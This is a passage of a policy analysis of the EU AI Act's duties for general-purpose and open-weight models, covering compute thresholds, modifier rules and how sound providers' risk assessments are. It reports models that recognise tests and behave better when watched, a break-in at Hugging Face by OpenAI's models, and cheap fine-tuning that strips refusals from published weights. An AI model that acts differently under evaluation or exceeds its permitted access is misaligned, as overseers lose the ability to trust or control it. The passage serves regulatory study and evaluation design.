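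An open-weight model qualifies only if its licence allows anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute it. A research-only licence is too narrow, so the small version of the protein model ESM3, which Qureshi and colleagues describe as free for academic and research purposes, would probably fail even if the Commission treated it as general-purpose. A licence also fails if it requires companies with very many users to ask for separate permission, as Meta's Llama licences do for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The provider may require credit, and may forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and objective.

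The provider may not charge for the model, even indirectly. The guidelines count compulsory support contracts as payment, as well as licences that are free for academics but not for businesses. Requiring users' personal data also counts, unless the provider needs the data only for the model's security. The provider may still sell optional extras, such as support or a premium version.

Finally, the provider must publish the weights together with information on the model's architecture and use. This information must cover at least the model's capabilities and limitations, its input and output types, and the technical means of building it into a system.

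The guidelines let a provider check the identity of people who download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. This check can only slow the model's spread, because the model's licence must allow any verified user to pass copies on to anyone else.

Providers of open-weight models lose their exemption when the model has systemic risk. The legislators created the exemption to encourage research and innovation, and because they considered a model with published weights, architecture and usage information transparent enough already. But that information doesn't show how much the model would help someone build a weapon. Finding out takes testing, which Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires with no exception for open models. A Chinese or American developer whose open model is classified as having systemic risk must therefore provide the documentation,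 appoint an EU representative and meet the four additional duties all at once.

### How close are the current models?

The formula C ≈ 6ND, with only the active parameters counted, gives a rough idea of which open-weight models exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. *Kimi K2* (2025), by the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters, that V4 Flash has 13 billion, and that each was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. Lockwood, in *deepseek v4 pro*, puts the Pro version's training data at 33 trillion tokens.

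| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | 6ND in FLOP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 13 billion | over 32 trillion | at least 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |

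V4-Pro is too close to the threshold for the formula to determine whether it crosses it. The gap is 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3% of the main training run, and training on one trillion more tokens would close it. The formula also leaves out several sources of computation that could close the gap. V4-Pro can process texts of a million tokens, and 6ND ignores the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the series also has extra modules that learn to predict more than one token ahead.

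After the main training run, DeepSeek also trained separate specialist models for different fields and then combined them into one model by distillation. Under the distillation rule, the specialists' training may not count, but training the final model with their guidance does. Only DeepSeek has the figures needed to calculate the total training compute, and even its own estimate may be off by 30%.

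For Kimi K3, the successor to K2, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters and promised the weights by 27 July 2026. The total says little about compute, but SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that the model activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time. If the experts are equally large and contain all the parameters, this makes 50 billion active ones:

2.8 × 10^12 × 16/896 = 5 × 10^10

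Any parameters outside the experts are used for every token and would raise the figure, so 50 billion is a minimum. K3 would therefore cross the threshold after training on at most 33 trillion tokens. If it had been trained on only as much data as K2, it might have reached about half the threshold.

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has 49 billion active parameters, the same number as V4-Pro, and would cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold if trained on about 34 trillion tokens. Earlier models from two other Chinese developers were further below the threshold. Z.ai's GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which took about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash has 15 billion active parameters and was trained on 27 trillion tokens, which took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Their successors may have used more compute.

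### What follows if strong models stay below the threshold

Llama 3.1 405B is two years old and far above the threshold, while V4-Pro, almost certainly the more capable model, may be below it. Better methods explain much of this, and they keep improving. SemiAnalysis cites Moonshot's claim that K3 gets about 2.5 times as much out of its compute as K2 did. If that is right, 10^25 FLOP now achieves what would have required 2.5 × 10^25 a year earlier.

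The Commission reads the Act as not requiring a provider below the threshold to notify it. If the provider's licence also meets the conditions for the exemption, the provider does not need to prepare documentation for the authorities or appoint a representative in the EU. A Chinese laboratory could then publish one of the strongest open models in the world and have to provide only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The AI Office would learn of the model only when it was released. K3 may not qualify for the exemption, because its page on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face lists the licence as "other", meaning that it is not a standard licence. Its terms would have to meet each of the Commission's conditions.

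Article 55 still covers a model below the threshold if it matches the most advanced models. But open-weight models have usually been somewhat behind the best closed ones, so the provider of an open-weight model can plausibly say that it is not at the frontier. The Act compares only capabilities here, even though a model slightly behind the frontier may be more dangerous as a download than the leading model is behind an API, where the provider can block users.

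The Commission can designate such a model, but the criterion of 10,000 registered business users works badly for open weights. A company that downloads the weights from a public repository normally doesn't register with the provider. Even if half of Europe's software firms ran the model, the count would include only those that also used the provider's own API.

### Assessing a model that anyone can change

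An open-weight provider that falls under Article 55 goes through the same steps as any other, from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. The results differ mainly because releasing the weights affects the safeguards.

Filters on inputs and outputs are separate programs that run next to the model, so a user who downloads the weights can simply leave them out. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests does become part of the weights, but further training can undo it. Suppose someone trains Llama 3.1 405B on 10,000 examples of obedient answers, each 1,000 tokens long. The compute needed is

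6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

If an H100 chip runs at the speed the Commission assumes, this takes about 14 chip-hours. The model does not fit on one chip, so the person would rent several for an hour or two. The number of examples is an assumption, but a small company could afford even a hundred times as many.

The European Commission's text of the Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attacks by fine-tuning, considering how the provider releases the model. The more the provider's decision depends on the safeguards, the more thoroughly evaluations must test them. Evaluations must also consider how likely the safeguards are to fail in future. Testers must be as skilled as the likely misusers, who can retrain the model if its weights are published. A provider that publishes weights should therefore evaluate a version that its own staff have tried to make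 dangerous, because serious attackers will not use the version with its safeguards intact.

Once its model reaches its cyber tier, Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples, must restrict the model's advanced cyber functions to customers it has checked. It can do this through an API, but it could not check who used the model if it published the weights. The tier that triggers a safeguard for a closed model would therefore rule out publishing the weights. The Code does not ban open release at any level of capability, but a provider can have to rule it out to follow its own Framework.

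Some safeguards hold up better than others after a model's weights are published. If a company removes dangerous material from the training data, a user who wants the missing knowledge has to find it and teach it to the model, which is probably harder than removing the model's refusals. The Code also suggests offering tools that others can use to reduce the risk, although these only help prevent unintended harm.

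From the day of release, the provider's safety margin also has to cover risks that may grow later, because the provider cannot recall a published model. It can take down its download page and change the licence for future users, but existing copies keep working. Those copies may become more useful to attackers as people develop better tools and cheaper ways to retrain the model.

A company can gain some time by first offering its model only through an API. The Code gives not publishing the weights "initially" as an example of a safeguard. The company should treat later publication as a new decision, because the Code lists release strategy as a source of risk. If publication materially increases the risk, the model no longer counts as similarly safe to the API version. On a sensible reading, the company must then repeat the assessment and update its Model Report before publishing the weights.

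### Security and monitoring once the weights are public

The duty to protect a model's weights ends when they become available for download, since anyone can then get them without stealing them. The Code does not specify who must have published them, so if it is read literally, the duty would also end if a thief put stolen weights online, though by then the company would have a serious incident to report.

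The exemption for models whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model people can already download is also sensible, but its wording raises two difficulties. First, the Code does not specify whether "inferior" refers to capabilities as a whole or to each risk, and a model that is weaker overall can still be better at, say, virology. Since Signatories have agreed to read the text in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, they should compare the models risk by risk.

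The other difficulty is that the glossary defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so the downloadable model in the comparison must be one too. If V4-Pro isn't one, a company with a weaker closed model cannot cite V4-Pro as grounds for dropping its security measures, even though any thief could download V4-Pro instead. The company could still cite Llama 3.1 405B if its own model is weaker than that.

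Monitoring continues after a provider publishes a model's weights, but the provider loses its best source of information. In the hospital attack example, Larkfield learned that its model was involved by searching its logs. It would have had no such logs if it had published the weights. The deadlines for incident reports run from the day a provider learns that its model was involved, so they may never start for an open-weight model.

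Providers of open-weight models can still do some monitoring. They can search software repositories and known malware for traces of their models, follow tests by the community, and give downstream modifiers a direct channel for reporting incidents. A provider that runs a chatbot or another product on its own model must monitor the model there. This will show how ordinary customers use the model, but people who want to hide their use have a strong reason to run their own copy.

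Providers of open-weight models can more easily give independent evaluators free access after release, because the Code accepts publication of the weights as a way of doing this. Outside researchers can then examine the model's inner workings without the company's permission. A provider would be unwise to publish the version with the fewest safeguards, but it can give evaluators supervised access to that version.

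Under the Code, monitoring lasts until the model's "retirement" from the market, which is hard to apply to open-weight models. A provider might claim that it retired a model by deleting the download page, even though thousands of copies exist and several other websites still offer it. It would be odd if monitoring could stop then, because the risk would remain.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

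People who download a model often train it further and publish the result. The Act does not specify when such a downstream modifier becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the Commission assumes it does if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

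A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 7.1 million chip-hours, which would take 10,000 H100 chips about a month. A modifier that trains the whole model in the ordinary way uses the same compute per token (6N) as the original provider, so it would exceed the limit only by training on more than a third as many tokens, in this case 5.2 trillion. For DeepSeek-V3 the limit is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4.9 trillion tokens. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same additional data takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the limit.

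If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. This can put modifiers at a disadvantage when the original provider does not disclose its compute. If Meta had published no figures for Llama, a modifier could have become a provider with about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise take.

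A modifier that exceeds the limit on a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and new training data, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the duties in Article 55. According to the guidelines, this is because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk.

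The rule leaves a gap when the original model is just below the compute threshold. Suppose V4-Pro's total compute is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP and a European company trains it further with 0.5 × 10^24. The guidelines count the compute that went into the existing weights, so the new model's total is 1.02 × 10^25, above the threshold. But the company added only about 5% of the original compute, so by the rule of thumb it is not a provider. DeepSeek did not train the new version, and its own model is still below the threshold. The new model would be presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but nobody would clearly be responsible for assessing it.

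The rule applies to modifiers who are independent of the original provider. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's API, the provider usually still controls the weights, and the guidelines treat this as an important sign that the provider itself made the modification. With an open-weight model, the person who downloads it controls the weights.

### Who answers for smaller changes?

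Removing a model's safeguards takes hardly any compute. The example with 10,000 training examples would have to be about half a million times larger to reach the limit at which someone who modifies Llama 3.1 405B counts as a provider. By the rule of thumb, someone who publishes a version of a dangerous model that never refuses a request is not a provider and has no obligations to the AI Office.

The Commission could still argue otherwise. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the systemic risk, and compute is only an indication of that. A change that makes a model help with hacking requests it used to refuse should meet the test, however little compute it used. This would be the better reading, but it is hard to enforce because such versions often come from people who use pseudonyms and have no company behind them.

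The original provider remains responsible for its own assessment. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from the model's use, and the Code explicitly mentions attacks by fine-tuning, so a provider cannot claim that it was unforeseeable that users would remove an open model's safeguards. But the Act holds the provider responsible for poor preparation, not for the harm itself. A provider that tested a version without safeguards, found little danger and properly documented its reasons may have met its duties even if someone later causes damage with the model.

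A company that builds the modified model into a product can have duties as the provider of an AI system, for example if it sells the product for a high-risk use. The guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law, which covers compensation for victims. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, including software, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets injured people claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault. It also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control as a manufacturer, however much compute the modification used. However, the directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a stripped model for free may be liable only under national law.

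The guidelines also allow a developer to shift its duties to another company. If the developer clearly excludes the EU from the distribution and use of its model, and a company still builds the model into a product for the EU market, that company counts as the model's provider. For a model with systemic risk, this could be a small software firm that never saw the training data. The firm would have to assess a model it did not make, so it would be better off using a different one.

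### Mistral, Meta and the Chinese developers

The main open-weight developers have taken different positions towards the AI Office. Mistral has signed the whole Code and sits on the Signatory Taskforce, so it is in regular contact with the officials who supervise it.

Meta refused to sign the Code because it considered it legally uncertain and broader than the Act. Meta has published its own policy, the Frontier AI Framework. A late 2025 comparison of company policies with the Code by the Future of Life Institute lists version 1.1 of the framework, dated four days before Meta announced its refusal. The framework prescribes no fixed safeguards but gives examples, such as fine-tuning, filters against misuse, blocking access from certain countries, and a staged release that gives others time to prepare. Only some of these suit open weights. A staged release fits much better than filters and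 country blocks, which work on Meta's own services. A user can remove the filter from a downloaded model, and someone in a blocked country can get a copy from someone else.

The institute found no public safety framework from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Code either. A company outside the Code has no duty to publish a framework, and the developers may have internal ones. But outsiders have no framework to examine, so a European company that builds on these models has to test them itself or trust the developers.

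Their contact with the AI Office is just as hard to judge from outside. There is no public list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese developer has notified one. A developer that has not contacted the Office could still be fully compliant, because a model below the threshold with a suitable licence requires neither a notification nor an EU representative. Once a model crosses the threshold, failing to notify the Office is a breach. V4-Pro could be above or below the threshold, so DeepSeek is the developer the AI Office has most reason to question.

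Meta has until August 2027 to bring its older models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, into compliance because they were on the market before 2 August 2025. By then, people will have been downloading Llama 3.1 405B for three years. Meta can still evaluate the model and document its risks, but it is too late to decide whether to publish the weights.

### Do the rules ask too much of open release, or too little?

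Developers of open-weight models can object that the same rules burden them more. If two companies train equally capable models, one could release its model through an API with filters and identity checks while the other would have to keep its weights private. The open developer also has to fund the same weeks of testing, though it may earn nothing from downloads. If the costs are too high, fewer companies will publish strong models, European firms will depend more on a few American APIs, and researchers will have fewer models they can examine without permission.

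The difference in treatment between open and closed models is mostly justified because the risks differ. An attacker who downloads a model gets it without the protections that a closed provider's assessment relies on. Open developers have a better argument that if people can already download an equally capable model, another one adds little risk, and it makes no sense to assess it as if it were the only one available.

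Under the Code, providers can rely on this argument for security, but less so for safety. There, they may take other models on the market into account but must still justify the remaining risk as acceptable. This limit seems right, because otherwise every company could excuse its model by pointing to the previous one.

Those who want stricter rules can point out that the Code treats open-weight releases much like API releases, even though an open-weight release cannot be undone. A provider can still restrict or switch off a model behind an API if the AI Office objects late. But if the provider of an open-weight model uses the 15-day extension for its Model Report, the office could be reading the first full account of the risks three weeks after copies began to spread.

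This is the more serious objection, but the EU could address it without a ban by requiring providers to offer a model with systemic risk through an API for a fixed period, perhaps two months, before publishing the weights. The AI Office would have the Model Report at the start of that period, and outside evaluators could test the model while the provider could still change it. The provider would lose some time but could charge for API access in the meantime. The delay would be less burdensome than a general approval requirement, and it would apply only to releases that can't be reversed.

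Even so, such a rule would not cover a strong model below the threshold unless the Commission designated it first. It would also work only if developers cared about the European market. Weights published in China or the United States reach Europe within minutes, regardless of the licence terms.

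## How good are the providers' assessments so far?

Outsiders can only partly judge the providers' assessments, because the Model Reports that providers send to the AI Office are confidential. Researchers have instead studied the companies' published frameworks, the benchmarks they cite and the behaviour of their models. On this evidence, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test seriously for some risks, while most other developers publish little evidence of such testing. Even the best assessments look weak on harmful manipulation and loss of control.

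A provider can fail by not testing for a risk, by testing for it badly, or by drawing a conclusion that its tests do not support. These failures need different remedies, since a better benchmark will not help much if a company's executives can ignore the result.

### What the frameworks covered

The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers in late 2025. Five had published a safety policy, and these policies unevenly covered the four risks that the Code requires providers to assess.

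| Developer and date of policy | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; the rest under research | Yes | Self-improvement; autonomy under research | Not listed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | Under evaluation | Automated AI research | Left out |
| Meta, July 2025 | Biological and chemical | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
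| xAI, August 2025 | Mainly biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | Only deception of users |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Automated AI research; misalignment as "exploratory" | Yes |

Google DeepMind came closest to covering all four. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their policies before the final Code came out in July 2025, so the gaps in those policies show how far the companies had got on their own and don't mean that they broke a commitment.

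Anthropic and Google DeepMind differed most clearly on harmful manipulation. Anthropic recognised that very persuasive models could be dangerous, but after consulting experts it concluded that persuasion was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. Google DeepMind listed manipulation as one of three types of misuse and set a capability threshold for it, called a Critical Capability Level. It cited "early research" to justify its choice of risks but described no formal method for selecting them.

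Anthropic's answer was arguably more candid, since nobody has a good way to measure a model's power over whole populations. But Signatories can no longer give that answer, because the Code requires a measurable tier for manipulation. Even a crude threshold is useful in practice, because the company must run some test to find out whether its model has reached it. After the Code's first year, OpenAI's 2026 framework for EU and Californian law still has no such tier.

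The policies also contained little risk modelling. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all required it, but according to the Future of Life Institute, none of them published its methods or a list of its scenarios. Meta included qualitative scenarios. xAI divided the making of biological and chemical weapons into five critical steps that its models should not help with, but did not combine the steps into a scenario. Without scenarios, a reader cannot judge whether a company has tested for the right attacker.

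Legal duties may already have changed how OpenAI defines severe harm. In its April 2025 policy, the company counted harm as severe only if it meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The figures in its 2026 framework are much lower, probably more because of California's law than the EU's.

A comparison of this kind shows only what companies have written down. A company may do more than its policy requires, or less.

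### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, also considers tests that companies have carried out. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine developers under 37 indicators, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. Five companies also answered a questionnaire. Two of the index's six areas relate directly to Article 55.

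| Developer | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Z.ai | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers, but its lead was narrow and two other providers got the same grade. The reviewers praised Anthropic's evaluations of automated AI research and of scheming, and its efforts to draw out what its models can do. They found large gaps at xAI, which had published no test results on automated AI research.

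Signing the Code does not predict these grades well. Mistral signed the whole Code and came last overall, while Meta refused to sign it and came fourth. Mistral may have a Framework that it has not published, which the Code allows in some cases. The F is therefore good evidence that outsiders cannot check Mistral's work, but weaker evidence that the work is missing.

The same problem affects all the grades. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. It could not assess how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator counted, and not every expert graded every area. Evidence collection ended on 3 June, so the grades do not reflect the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

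Small changes in grade between editions mean little. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented the previous edition, which covered eight companies. Since then, the overall grades of four of the eight have fallen and only Meta's has risen. But OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept it at C+, and the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer between editions. The wide gap between the top three companies and the rest is more reliable.

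### Which risks do the common benchmarks test?

Companies often support claims about their models with scores on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether such benchmarks test what the Code covers. They chose five benchmarks from the technical reports of five large developers. They also included a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether questions written by experts for the most advanced models tested this better.

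The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted each question by the 13 capabilities and nine propensities taken from the Code. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's sorting. Agreement between the model and the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

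On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions touched on a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% touched on unreliable performance. No questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Five tested autonomy, 17 tested knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 tested offensive cyber skills.

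Prandi and colleagues then grouped these abilities and tendencies under the four compulsory risks.

| Risk | Questions | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

Even the 0.4% figure overstates the share of questions that test for loss of control. Of the 844 questions, 813 are about misalignment with human intentions, and most of those test whether the model knows ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model can define utilitarianism correctly and still resist being shut down. Excluding all 813 leaves 31 questions, or about one in 6,300 of the total.

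The 88% figure for manipulation is misleading in the other direction. It is so high because the grouping, which had to be constructed for the study, includes every question on made-up facts and on social bias. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive, so the 88% doesn't show that companies know how to assess this risk.

There are other reasons to treat the percentages with caution. The paper counts 115,700 questions for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but about 100,000 of them appear to be practice questions that developers don't use to score their models. The paper also leaves out SecureBio, a biological test, although its review found that OpenAI and Anthropic use it. It acknowledges that companies commission specialised and often confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR. The result therefore shows that a provider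 could report excellent scores on the best-known benchmarks without having tested for loss of control, but not that providers never test for it.

### Have later benchmarks closed the gap?

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes cybersecurity as a fairly mature field with tests based on industry standards. It reports that several efforts are under way for biological and chemical weapons, and that work on manipulation and loss of control is at an early stage. One manipulation test has a model try to talk another model into transferring money, which may reveal little about how the first model would affect voters. For loss of control, the study cites METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. This measures what an agent could do without supervision, but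 not whether it would resist control.

Vanschoren uses safety benchmarks for a slightly different purpose, to determine which models should count as having systemic risk. He argues that capability is an incomplete guide, because a model somewhat behind the frontier may still help with a cyber-attack and a very capable one may be hard to misuse. He concludes that the EU should combine a capability trigger with benchmarks that test directly for harmful behaviour.

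He proposes two stages of testing to limit the cost. Every general-purpose model would first take cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that cross a threshold, or that companies intend for high-risk fields such as medical diagnostics, would then take more expensive tests for particular risks. Expert groups would revise the benchmarks, possibly every six months, and human testers would look for dangers that fixed questions miss.

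Safety benchmarks would help catch efficient models below the compute threshold. But a provider could train its model to refuse the benchmark's questions. If a good safety score could then keep a capable model out of the systemic-risk class, the provider would in effect be relying on its safeguards, an argument the Commission already rejects when a provider asks for an exception. Safety benchmarks should therefore be able to bring models into the class but not keep them out. The study's term, a "combination" of the two triggers, leaves this open. The study reflects its author's opinion, not the Commission's, and he wrote it when only the third draft of the Code was available.

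### What happens when testers change the question

A provider can test for the right risk and still learn little if its model saw the questions during training or refuses only familiar wordings. In September 2026, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues tested 18 models for this kind of weakness (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*). They took 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks and assigned them to the Code's four risks.

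The researchers first gave each model the original item. They then paraphrased it, changed its tone, framed it differently, and asked the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they put the request into an invented workplace, with instructions for the model, background documents and some pressure to finish the task. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. The worst-case score averages a model's lowest result on each item, whether from a rewording or the workplace scenario. The scores of five models illustrate the range.

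| Model | Original | Reworded | Scenario | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.8 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 16.2 |

Rewording alone changed no model's mean score by as much as four points, and a few models did slightly better. The scenarios made a much larger difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost more than 20 points and Mistral Medium 3.5 about 16, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained eight. A company that tested only bare questions would have missed most of DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakness.

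Emmerson and colleagues emphasise a different result, which is that scores fall by 14 to 37 points when the worst case replaces the average. Part of that fall is a mathematical certainty, because the lowest of several scores cannot be higher than their average. Suppose each answer from Claude Sonnet 5 were simply safe or unsafe, and its failures were independent. Its chance of giving a safe answer to all four rewordings and in the scenario would be

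0.850^4 × 0.907 ≈ 0.47

Its worst-case score would then be about 47, but the actual score was 73. The model's failures must be concentrated on certain requests, so a provider can look for what those requests have in common.

The worst case is still the better figure for misuse, because someone who wants help with an attack can rephrase the request until the model answers. If the model answers once in five attempts, the four refusals are no reassurance to the provider.

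The test has its own weaknesses. Rewriting a question can change what it tests. A human compared 96 rewritten questions with the originals and found that 83% still tested the same harm. For manipulation, only four of eight did, so that rate is rough. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, graded many of the answers, and models from these two companies scored best. A strong bias toward their own companies' models is unlikely, because the graders agreed with humans about as well as the humans agreed with each other, but this check covered fewer than 100 answers.

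More importantly, the scores measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, not how useful its help would be. Llama 3.1 8B does badly in the worst case, but it is a small model from 2024 and probably could not contribute much to a sophisticated attack. For this reason, the dashboard lets users give weight to capability. The Code also requires a provider to find out what its model can do with its safeguards removed, which a refusal test cannot show.

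A company can release a fairly well-behaved model without having assessed it properly, so a model's good behaviour isn't evidence of a good assessment either. In the dashboard's overview, xAI ranks third of nine companies, ahead of Google, although the *AI Safety Index* gave xAI's risk assessment a D-.

This open test makes progress on closing the gap in loss of control by including benchmarks on deception, power-seeking and misalignment. However, only 550 of the 12,039 answers that both grading models scored concerned loss of control, compared with 6,605 for manipulation. The count leaves out items with a fixed correct answer, so the imbalance may be smaller than it looks.

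### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported in 2025 that the model recognised many of the company's alignment tests as tests, and generally behaved unusually well when it did. This finding is credible because the company had nothing to gain from publishing it, but it doesn't show how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the tests.

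Repeating the test does not solve this problem. If the model recognises a cyber test every time, a hundred runs will only make Larkfield, the invented company from the earlier examples, more confident in the wrong number.

Emmerson and colleagues designed realistic scenarios partly to reduce this problem, but the results are hard to interpret. Seven of the 18 models, including all those from Anthropic, behaved more safely in the scenarios than when asked the bare question. The added context may have made the harmful purpose more obvious, or the models may have noticed that the scenarios were artificial. In the one example that the paper prints in full, the instructions describe a propaganda assistant that works without "ethical constraints", which is not how a real customer would usually describe a product. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, so the higher scores do not prove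 that these models are safer in real use.

A provider can compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as far as privacy allows, or build its tests from real tasks. It can also read the model's intermediate reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, although that reasoning may omit some of what affects the answer. None of these methods is sufficient by itself, so a provider can take seriously the Code's duty to minimise the risk of deception during testing and still not fully meet it. A sensible provider would widen its safety margin when it finds signs that the model recognises its tests.

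### Conclusions that the tests do not support

A provider may also run reasonable tests and then make a decision that does not follow from the results. This is most likely if its thresholds are vague or if the people who release the model do not have to act on the results.

Google DeepMind provides an example of good practice. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro model reached none of the company's Critical Capability Levels, but it passed an alert threshold for cyber-attacks that was set below the first level. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company responded by testing more often and speeding up its safeguards.

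Anthropic's decision on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is more debatable. Under its policy, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it used four times as much effective compute as before or had six months of further training. The company judged that Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" than earlier models and so didn't need one. It relied instead on automated tests and comparisons, and said these let it confidently rule out the next level of danger. This resembles the Code's exception for models that are similarly safe or safer. But the lighter testing supports that conclusion less strongly than a comprehensive assessment would, so "confidently" may overstate it.

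At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and recommends safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, although a board committee can reverse the leadership's decision. Executives normally have the last word in a company, but outsiders would trust this arrangement more easily if OpenAI had to publish each case in which its leadership overruled the group.

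xAI's policy went furthest in separating the decision from the tests. It linked some restrictions to benchmark results, but also argued that the expected benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". That can be true, since a single benchmark may be wrong. However, xAI did not define how it would weigh the benefits or who would decide. A model could fail every test and the policy would still permit its release. The *AI Safety Index* found the same weakness in 2026 and called xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding.

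According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The reason is commercial, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers without making the world much safer. But the three that have signed the Code must still hold back a model whose risks they find unacceptable, even if a competitor does not. A company's own test results would be the best evidence against it if it relied on its new wording to release such a model in the EU.

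## What can the Commission do when it doubts an assessment, and what has it done?

When the AI Office doubts a provider's assessment, it normally talks to the provider before using any formal power. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these technical compliance dialogues as the Office's preferred first tool. They were almost its only tool in the first year the duties applied. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model, require a provider to take a model off the market, and impose fines. Only the Commission can enforce these rules against model providers (Orrick, 2024), but national authorities can ask it to act under Article 88 of the Act.

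By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information. It had not announced an evaluation, an order to a provider, formal proceedings or a fine.

### The powers and what triggers them

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs them for its work |
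| 92 | Evaluate the model | The information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk at EU level |
| 93 | Request mitigation measures | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about such a risk |
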